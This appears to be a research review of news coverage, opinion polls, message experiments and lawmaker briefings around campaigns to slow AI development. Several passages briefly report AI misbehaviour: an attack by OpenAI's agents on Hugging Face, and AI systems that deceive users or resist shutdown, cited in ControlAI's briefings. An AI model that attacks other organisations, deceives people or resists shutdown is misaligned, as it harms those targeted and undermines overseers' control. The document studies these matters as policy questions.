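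In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024. They also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They conclude that whether to slow AI down or speed it up is central to one of the three main debates through which people make sense of the technology. This shows that the speed of AI development has become a familiar subject, but not whether journalists attribute that speed to competition. The interviews describe how professionals think, and newspaper readers may think differently.

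A British study led by J. Scott Brennen in 2018 found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, including national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. If that pattern has lasted, the readers most likely to see stories about extinction are also the most likely to see stories about foreign rivals, and foreign rivalry is a common argument against slowing AI development.

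João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that all three papers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. Magalhães argues that this sense of inevitability served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology altogether. Campaigners for a pause have the same complaint, since readers who think nobody can stop AI have little reason to support a group that wants to. Yet the campaigners' own description of an "out-of-control race" may strengthen the impression that AI can't be stopped.

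### Before and after the 2023 letters

The pause letter of March 2023 and the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of May 2023 are the obvious events for measuring how campaigns affect news coverage. Their effects are hard to isolate, however, because ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, had already changed how much journalists wrote about AI.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's launch with coverage from the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*. They used software to label each sentence about AI with the type of situation it described and the role of everyone in it. In the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", for example,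 the situation is a warning and the artists are the speakers.

After the launch, the number of articles rose tenfold. Experts and political leaders became more prominent, and the articles linked AI more closely with dangers and risks. The pause letter probably contributed to this, but the researchers treated December to May as a single period, so readers cannot separate the letter's effect from the product's. The researchers make no causal claim. The talk of danger also includes warnings unrelated to the letter, such as those from artists, which the researchers give as an example.

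The Spanish data are more useful here because García-Orosa and colleagues give monthly figures. The number of passages about risk peaked in April, May and November 2023. The researchers link these peaks to the two letters, the British government's AI Safety Summit and Sam Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI.

The newspapers were also publishing more about AI in general, so it helps to compare the number of risk passages per article. April had 34 passages about risk for every 100 articles, compared with 22 in May and 24 in November. The pause letter appeared in late March, so its effect should show in April. Passages about threats to civilisation and humanity ran at about 10 per 100 articles in each of the three peak months, and at about 3 per 100 in the other nine months combined.

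The newspapers' attention to AI risk seems to have lasted for weeks and then faded. By July and August, they printed only about 14 passages on risk per 100 articles about AI. The researchers attribute the drop to the Spanish summer holidays, but holidays would better explain a fall in the number of articles about AI than a fall in mentions of risk per article.

The link with the letters themselves is weaker. García-Orosa and colleagues see the influence of the extinction statement in May's figures, but its organisers published it on 30 May, so something else must have caused most of that month's coverage. Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, had left Google at the start of May and begun to warn publicly about AI. Daily counts and a comparison with countries where the letters received little notice would help test this link.

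The study also misses warnings that use words such as "danger" or "threat" instead of "risk". Its figures for one newspaper are impossible as printed, because it lists 282 passages about AI risk as a subset of 111 passages about risk of any kind.

The newest articles in any of these samples date from 2024, so none of the studies covers September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. That episode would be hard to analyse even with daily data, because an article from the following week might stem from Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call, the earlier attack by OpenAI's agents or a campaign group that put a reporter in touch with a source. Researchers can count articles to measure how long a wave of coverage lasted, but to find out who started it they would have to ask journalists where their stories came from, or compare press releases with the articles that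 followed.

### Does the press spread panic?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, accuses journalists of helping to create an "AI panic". Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* summarises her argument that reporters put claims about possible extinction first because frightening stories attract readers, and that this draws attention away from present problems such as discrimination and the environmental cost of AI. *The AI technopanic and its effects* includes the more specific claim that existential risk gets most of the attention. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* criticises the media for giving the public a science-fiction story in which AI will either save everyone or kill everyone.

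Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. He finds that coverage is led by industry and generally positive, "even uncritical". In the 2018 British study, nearly 60 percent of articles were tied to a company's product, initiative or announcement, and a third of the people cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found very few critical voices. In a review of 30 studies from various countries, most reported largely positive coverage with an economic slant.

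The panic charge is wrong about the quantity of coverage, at least up to late 2024, since 7 percent of articles about harm is far from most of the attention. Freethink quotes Northwestern University professor Nick Diakopoulos lamenting "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". He later co-wrote the 27-country study that produced the 7 percent figure. In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues found that opinion writers put more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards.

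The best evidence for the charge comes from Spain, where threats to civilisation and humanity were the largest category of statements about risk, at 28 percent. But that category includes autonomous weapons, disinformation campaigns and espionage as well as extinction, and risks to individuals made up another 26 percent. There is little sign that one crowded out the other, since mentions of risks to individuals rose from 9 to 24 between March and April 2023, when talk of catastrophe was also growing.

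If total coverage grows tenfold, as it did after ChatGPT, readers may come across mentions of extinction far more often even if the topic's share of coverage stays small. Most of these studies also treat all mentions alike, although those on the front page or in a headline matter more than those near the end of an article. Early research found that British headlines about generative AI swung between great promise and imminent danger, which Nielsen accepts is closer to what Weiss-Blatt describes.

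Most of the research behind the favourable picture also predates ChatGPT, and its findings were mixed even then. Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of the articles they studied, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 percent. *The Wall Street Journal* was mostly positive, while the other two newspapers were more often negative. Extravagant promises were rare, and reporters more often wrote that AI had fallen short of expectations.

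When chief executives warn about extinction, the same article can be both industry-led and frightening, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. Business voices in the Spanish newspapers peaked in May 2023, when talk of catastrophe was also high. García-Orosa and colleagues suggest that product launches may explain the peak, but executives' warnings could explain it equally well. Some of the journalists in their sample suspected that companies were promoting distant dangers to avoid regulation of present ones. Newspapers may therefore carry campaigners' warnings but leave it to the companies to say what should be done.

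Counting articles cannot show whether coverage is out of proportion, because that depends on how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects a catastrophe, for example, will think 7 percent is far too little.

### What Dutch readers took from the news

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, tested whether news about ChatGPT changed what people in the Netherlands thought of it. Theorists of moral panics expect coverage of a new technology to increase and become more negative, and public opinion to follow. The researchers registered their plans in advance and combined a content analysis with repeated surveys of the same people, which can provide stronger evidence of effects than either method alone.

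One study examined 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT, published between January and October 2023 in 17 print and online outlets. A language model rated every sentence about ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive, and its ratings agreed fairly well with a human coder's on a test of 100 sentences (alpha 0.78). An article's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones.

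The survey ran in five waves. After checks for careless answers, the analysis included 1,212 people in early 2023 and 750 by the autumn. Respondents said whether they had heard of ChatGPT. Those who had heard of it rated on seven-point scales how much it would affect society and whether it would make society better or worse.

To link the two, the researchers estimated how much news about ChatGPT each person had probably seen. For each outlet, they multiplied the number of days a week the person read it by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the four weeks before the survey, then added up the results. If one newspaper had published 20 such articles and another 10, a person who read the first five days a week and the second two days a week would score 5 × 20 + 2 × 10 = 120. To study the effect of tone, they also multiplied each outlet's part of the sum by the average tone of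 its articles.

People who saw more coverage learned about ChatGPT sooner. Among otherwise average respondents who had not yet heard of it, the model predicts that 54 percent of those with high exposure would hear of it by the next wave, against 45 percent of those with low exposure. Coverage had no detectable effect on opinions. Reading more negative articles did not make people more pessimistic about ChatGPT's influence, and reading articles that presented it as powerful did not make them expect it to have more influence.

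The press and the public did not become more alarmed either. The tone of the articles stayed about the same, and the proportion of negative sentences fell slightly. Over the year, respondents came to expect a somewhat smaller and slightly more positive effect on society. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out that year, so whatever effect they had on Dutch opinion, they did not turn people against the best-known AI product.

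The result fits agenda-setting, an old idea in media research that the news influences which issues people think about more than it influences their opinions. For an advocacy organisation, coverage would then be much more useful for getting an issue noticed than for persuading people. However, hearing of a product is very different from caring about an issue, which is what PauseAI's leaders say lawmakers need.

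The study may also have missed some effects. The researchers asked people only once, at the start, which outlets they read, and had to assume that readers saw the articles. Such rough measurement tends to hide small effects, and it could not distinguish respondents who remembered one alarming story from those who skipped it. The survey questions were about ChatGPT, not extinction or competition between companies, and people can like a chatbot and still want its maker to slow down. Comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones let the researchers rule out some alternative explanations, but not as many as an experiment with randomly assigned messages would.

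### Films and online creators

Campaigners can also bypass the press by making documentaries and other films, or by paying people with an online following to explain the danger. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film about small autonomous drones that kill people. The film spread widely online. A group that makes a film can keep its own wording and does not need a news event or an editor's approval. But viewers may trust a message less when they learn who paid for it.

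Newspaper samples do not capture what people see on social media. Dubèl and colleagues accounted for how much their respondents used YouTube, Twitter and TikTok, but did not analyse what they saw there. View counts cannot fill this gap, because they include people who already agreed and people who stopped watching after ten seconds. Researchers could adapt the Dutch study's design by repeatedly asking the same people which channels they watch and what they think about AI, then comparing their answers before and after a channel runs a sponsored video.

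## Opinion polls and experiments on campaign messages

The Dutch study could only estimate which articles its respondents had read. In a survey experiment, by contrast, researchers randomly give respondents different texts and then ask everyone the same questions, so any difference in the average answers comes from the texts or from chance. Researchers have tested warnings about extinction, lost jobs and harm to children in this way, but rarely the race argument. Of the experiments described here, only one, from 2018, used a message about a race, the one between the US and China.

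### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics of the 2023 open letters argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. The editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The objection runs as follows:

1. The public, lawmakers and funders have limited attention and money for the problems of AI.
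2. Warnings about extinction use up some of both.
3. Without the warnings, much of that attention and money would go to present harms, such as biased systems, misinformation and loss of privacy.
4. Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract individuals from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read five about immediate harms, another read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New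 York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
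| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Only one result, the fall of 0.42 points, fits the distraction objection. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. That experiment's published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on a ten-point scale, so a large distraction effect is unlikely. Respondents thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

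However, people can rate every danger on a list highly, whereas an editor who puts a story about extinction on the front page has to leave another story off it. The control group does not reflect that choice, because the people in it read nothing about AI.

The result answers the objection as it applies to individuals' concern, but not as it applies to institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, offer some evidence on lawmakers and funders. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Organisations that work on AI ethics have continued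 to find funding. The researchers conclude that the objection is largely unsupported, though they accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, one of the main targets of the objection. The examples also show that present harms still received attention, but not how much they would have received without the warnings. A committee that spends a month on superintelligence has less time for automated welfare decisions, unless the warnings also persuade it to hold more hearings. Researchers could look for such effects by comparing committee agendas and foundations' grants from before and after 2023.

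### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

Campaigners may have a more practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

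Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People rejected messages about inequality, mental health and extinction more often than they chose them, and those about extinction ranked last.

A worked example shows how large a gap between themes must be to be meaningful. Each person answers 15 questions with four messages each, which makes 60 showings, or 10 per theme. Across 1,063 people, each theme gets 10,630 showings. A message scores 1 when a person picks it as most compelling, −1 when they pick it as least compelling, and 0 otherwise.

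Suppose that people picked jobs messages as the most compelling in 30 percent of showings and as the least compelling in 20 percent, and that these percentages were reversed for extinction messages. (The percentages are invented.) Jobs would score 0.10 and extinction −0.10, a difference of 0.20. Individual scores would have a variance of 0.49. If all the answers were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be 1.96 × √(0.49/10,630 + 0.49/10,630), or about 0.02.

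Because one person's ten reactions to a theme will resemble one another, a more cautious calculation counts each person once per theme. This reduces the sample size from 10,630 to 1,063 and gives a margin of error of about 0.06. A difference of 0.20 is well above that margin, while a difference of 0.03 is below it.

The gap between jobs and extinction probably holds too. Jobs scored above zero and extinction below it, and extinction came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The order of the bottom three themes is much less certain. Mental health did badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rises to zero, above both inequality and extinction.

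A larger uncertainty remains however many people respond, because three sentences are a tiny sample of everything a campaigner might say about extinction. If messages on the same theme typically differ from their average by 0.10, the margin of error for comparing two themes in general, rather than just these sentences, is about 0.23. Even the hypothetical gap of 0.20 would fall within that margin. The result for children is more certain than most because the three messages on that theme had similar scores.

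The method also forces people to rank messages, so it cannot show that the lowest-ranked message has no effect. A warning about extinction might move many people to act and still rank below one about jobs. The researchers also did not observe whether anyone signed a petition. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

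Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risk, and hope that anger over present harms will lead to audits, liability and safety tests that also help with future harms. They admit that a campaign might achieve only age limits for chatbots. This is a serious problem for groups that want to end the AI race, since companies could obey such a law and keep racing.

### Fear, hope and a real incident

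The tone of a warning also matters. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned participants to a control group or to read one of three articles about how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. One article focused on the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

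The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. About 2 percent of the control group rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 9 percent of those who read the fearful article. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work, and they found the article more credible than the fearful one.

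If these results hold up, frightening people would work better for a group that wants a pause, but a hopeful message would work nearly as well for one that wants a regulator. Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so an article's effect could come from something other than its tone.

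Campaigners often cite chief executives who fear their own products, but Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that this persuades only part of the public. In focus groups the firm ran in July and August 2026, participants registered their reactions to a script. In the first round, the script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The firm reports that both liberals and conservatives now found catastrophic risks plausible.

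Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so it cannot attribute the whole improvement to the incident. Focus groups are also too small to represent the country. Even so, the result makes sense, because an event does not depend on anyone's motives and so persuades people who distrust the executives. Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies, including mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to convince people of the risk of extinction to win their support for rules.

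### The one test of a race message

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans about AI. They gave some respondents information about the risks of a US–China AI arms race, and others a nationalist message or one about AI's threat to humanity. They then asked about investing more in military AI and about cooperating with China to avoid an arms race.

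Information about the race slightly reduced support for military investment. The nationalist message and the message about humanity had no effect on people's policy preferences. The researchers conclude that anyone warning about the danger of an arms race has to explain the policy trade-offs, because people may not see that the military spending they favour could provoke the rivalry they want to avoid.

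This evidence gives the campaigners modest support, but it dates from 2018, when few Americans had used a chatbot and the rivalry with China over AI was much less familiar. People who have since heard politicians argue about that rivalry for years may be harder to persuade.

None of these experiments tested the argument that companies are racing each other, even though it appears in most of the campaigners' texts. Researchers could describe the same rushed release of a dangerous model to two groups, telling one that competition had forced the company to rush and the other that its executives wanted the money. If the first group were more likely to favour a law that binds every company, and the second to favour punishing the one company, the result would help show how much the race argument adds to an accusation of greed.

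### Limits of a single exposure

The people in these experiments saw each message once, with no rebuttal. In a real campaign they may hear a warning dozens of times, along with claims that it is exaggerated, that AI will cure diseases or that China will win. Repetition could strengthen the effects, and rebuttals could weaken or cancel them. Many people will also forget the message. The Dutch study found no such effect from months of real news, so shifts measured just after reading may not last.

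Engagious tested an opposing script that promised benefits for health, food and economic growth, but participants did not believe many of the promises. Some conservative men, however, raised their own objection that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated its own companies. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. A good test of the race argument would include the objection about China and a second round of questions some weeks later.

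### How many Americans want a slowdown

Polls show how much support campaigners can draw on, though not whether a message changed anyone's mind. In 2026, independent pollsters consistently found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held this view in February, while 2 percent said AI was advancing too slowly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71 percent from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64 percent in the autumn from the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

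The first and last figures are almost the same, even though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between those polls and AP-NORC polled in September, the month Jacob Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slower pace. Pollsters used slightly different questions, which could hide a small change, but there is no sign of a large one. Opinions about AI's personal effects had shifted more over the previous year. In March, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In the same poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

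Americans also seem to care more about controlling AI than about winning an AI race. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Slightly less than half said the same of competing with China. However, the question did not make people choose between controlling AI and competing with China, a choice that politicians who oppose a slowdown say is necessary.

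Americans "want to slow development but not stop it", according to the full title of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Fox News found in December 2025 that voters wanted to go slowly but disagreed over whether Congress or the industry should guide AI development, so support for a slower pace does not imply confidence in Congress. Only 27 percent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup (2026), so some voters who chose the industry may have done so because they saw no better option.

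### How wording moves the answer

Polls commissioned by advocacy groups, like independent ones, show that people want caution. They differ mainly in asking about stronger remedies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), 73 percent of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 percent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

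A pause "until proven safe" is easy to support because the wording implies that the only drawback is waiting for a test. In its own analysis, the Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that many respondents misjudged what AI can do. Just under half correctly assessed its ability to deceive people.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger safeguards, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of AI policies. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 78 percent preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, and 8 percent preferred no regulation. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no rules, 63 percent chose the ban. But when the choice was between standards and a ban on more powerful systems, only 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose standards. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore both cite accurate figures from the same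 poll to support their positions.

Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, tested whether earlier results would hold up with different wording. They polled 2,444 Americans in April 2023 for the think tank Rethink Priorities. The table compares some of their results, and some of the AI Policy Institute's, with answers to a different version of each question.

| Subject | One version | Another version |
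|---|---|---|
| More powerful AI, 2026 | Temporary ban or no rules: 63% choose the ban | Ban or mandatory standards: 21% choose the ban |
| Local data centres, 2026 | Support for banning them: 57% | With standards as an alternative: 38% |
| Pause on some AI research, 2023 | YouGov's wordings: 58–61% support | Elsey and Moss, with an opposing view included: 51% |
| Extinction caused by AI, 2023 | YouGov, no time limit: 44% very or somewhat likely | Elsey and Moss, within 10 years: 9% at least moderately likely |
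| More good than harm from AI, 2023 | Monmouth University, describing "computers that can think for themselves": 9% | Elsey and Moss: 48% |

Question wording cannot explain every difference. In one YouGov question that also included an opposing view, 60 percent still supported the pause. Monmouth found 55 percent support for a federal agency to regulate AI, like the one that approves drugs, and Elsey and Moss found 70 percent three months later with very similar wording. The pause letter appeared between those two polls, but so did a new generation of chatbots, and the pollsters drew their samples differently.

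Campaigners sometimes present these different kinds of evidence together. A memo from Public Citizen (2026) lists independent polls alongside others from the AI Policy Institute. One of the institute's polls found that 76 percent of voters prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". As worded in the memo, that option includes an argument in its favour, so a lawmaker should give the figure less weight than the results of Pew's simple question about speed. But support for some regulation is so high under so many wordings that no plausible correction would make it a minority view.

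### Agreement without urgency

People can want slower AI development even if they hardly ever think about AI. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, Elsey and Moss found that 72 percent of Americans worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI.

Fox News found 63 percent of voters extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. But that question was about AI alone. When the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, they ranked AI as a smaller problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, argue that lawmakers will listen to companies rather than voters as long as the public ranks AI below other problems.

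Google searches for "AI extinction" rose when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in May 2023, which is some evidence that a campaign can make people curious. But these searches stayed very low overall, and the British summit that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" reached far higher peaks after news reports of teenagers who had died, and in August 2025 searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Searches measure curiosity better than political commitment, but this pattern fits the strong results for messages about children.

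AI may matter more to voters as part of other problems than as an issue of its own. Futurion's Swedish survey *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse", 2026) asked people how serious various social problems were and how AI would change them over five years. Respondents expected AI to worsen nearly all of them. Campaigners can therefore reach people through worries they already have, but a voter angry about jobs may want retraining or new taxes rather than a slower AI race.

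### Safety or innovation

Making people choose between whole policies is a stricter way to measure what they want. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. A proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features independently, so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

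Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation (roughly 56 percent against 44). The other two features had about a quarter as much effect, with small overall preferences for government and for international rules. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and modest in India. In China it was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

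These results are more useful to campaigners than ordinary polls, because people read a balanced account of benefits and risks before choosing and had to give up some innovation to get safety. But the experiment did not specify how much innovation they would lose, or include the possibility that a rival country might pull ahead. Respondents in the US and China, the two countries in the race, were the least interested in international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, which is discouraging for groups that want a treaty.

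People with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Most lawmakers belong to this group. If lawmakers share the group's preferences, campaigners will find them less sympathetic than the voters in campaigners' polls.

### What local officials thought

For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later.

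| Local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Support government regulation of AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who support it | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who support it | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |

ChatGPT and the pause letter appeared between the two surveys, and the extinction statement came out while the second was under way. Campaigning may have contributed to the change, but Hatz and colleagues give more weight to ChatGPT and say they cannot rule out other influences. A third survey in early 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before the letters, would have helped to separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the letters.

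The officials were least certain about international questions. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict or the chance of a war between great powers. The argument about a US–China race depends on these subjects. Just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 percent felt adequately informed. This fits ControlAI's belief that politicians need someone to explain the danger to them. Yet three-quarters of the officials already supported regulation in 2023, so many of them did so before they felt they understood the subject.

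## Meetings with lawmakers in Britain and Canada

The British government was talking about catastrophic risks from AI in 2023, before any campaign group had begun briefing members of Parliament one by one. That November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

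The open letters of that spring probably influenced Sunak's language more than his decision to act. In a speech the week before the summit, he quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. In late March, a week after the pause letter, his ministers published a plan to regulate AI lightly, through existing regulators and without a new law. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of their conversation mentioned "existential threats". The Center for AI Safety's statement came out six days later, so it cannot explain the change of tone. The pause letter might, but so might the release of GPT-4, Geoffrey Hinton's public warnings or the three chief executives themselves.

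Nobody at the summit agreed to a pause. Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate". He founded an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test models.

### ControlAI's method

ControlAI began briefing British lawmakers in autumn 2024. Its campaign is the best-documented case of direct briefing on AI, although most of the documents come from the group itself or people close to it.

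Staff write to lawmakers who have never heard of them and ask for a meeting, which two staff members usually attend. They explain why superintelligence could cause human extinction and ask the lawmaker to sign a public statement. They meet some supportive lawmakers again to advise them on what to do next in Parliament. They have helped one MP draft an amendment and have given him a complete bill.

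Signers of the statement note that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives want reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", a phrase taken from the 2023 statement. They agree that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The text mentions neither a race between companies or states nor a ban. ControlAI asked for a ban later, once lawmakers knew the subject better, so signing this statement does not show support for one.

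### What the briefers learned

Leticia García Martínez leads this work in Britain. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she describes 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026. She gave 126 of them to lawmakers in person and the rest to their staff. About 42 percent were for MPs, 35 percent for members of the House of Lords and 22 percent for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

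Many lawmakers knew little about the technology. They were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists a shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to. An MP typically has two to five staff, who have little time for technical papers.

García Martínez found that lawmakers' reactions depended more on their background than on their party, though she had expected the parties to differ. Lawmakers were more receptive if they had studied computer science, had worked on a problem that requires coordination, such as climate change, or had a child in the technology industry. One lawmaker stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask what they could do about the problem, and she now raises practical steps earlier in the conversation.

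MPs and staffers told her at the start that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 lawmakers later did. This is surprising because extinction ranked last of six themes in the American message test. However, people in that test read three sentences, while the lawmakers could raise objections and hear the answers. ControlAI also never tried a comparable campaign about jobs or children, which might have collected more signatures.

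Her account suggests that colleagues persuaded lawmakers as much as arguments did. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, because each took a risk by signing alone. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to others, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. She also credits the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. She is well placed to notice what surprised people but less able to tell why they signed, since few politicians would tell a campaigner that they did it to please a colleague. Interviews with lawmakers who refused would help check her account.

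### How many lawmakers signed

The user lgonza and a co-author report in an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum that ControlAI had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures. The group had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office.

Westminster has 650 MPs and roughly 800 peers, so 93 supporters are a little over 6 percent of its members. The assessment's figure of 8.9 percent of "all parliamentarians" seems to come from dividing all 125 supporters by about 1,400, which is close to the membership of Westminster alone. Adding the 279 seats that the three devolved legislatures then had lowers the share to about 7 percent.

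About 48.5 percent of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been with such lawmakers, about 78 would have signed, so roughly a third or more of the supporters must have signed by email or before their meeting began. Some signed in response to constituents' emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with five to ten signatures.

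The 48.5 percent figure is also weak evidence about the lawmakers who never accepted a meeting. According to Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, the group wrote to every British lawmaker, and only a small minority had a briefing. Those who did were probably more interested in the subject than the rest.

The group gained supporters more slowly after December 2025, so the signatures alone do not support García Martínez's claim that the message was spreading "faster and faster" by early 2026. The group passed 100 supporters around December, after collecting about eight a month, and then added about five a month until May. The total was still "more than 125" at the end of July (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). The most willing lawmakers may have signed first, or the staff may have turned from collecting names to drafting legislation.

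### Was the campaign unusually fast?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen to vary in size, method and subject. For each campaign, they recorded how many people it had signed up, how long that took, how many staff it had, and how demanding and unfamiliar its request was. They conclude that ControlAI recruited lawmakers at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer resources than any comparable campaign.

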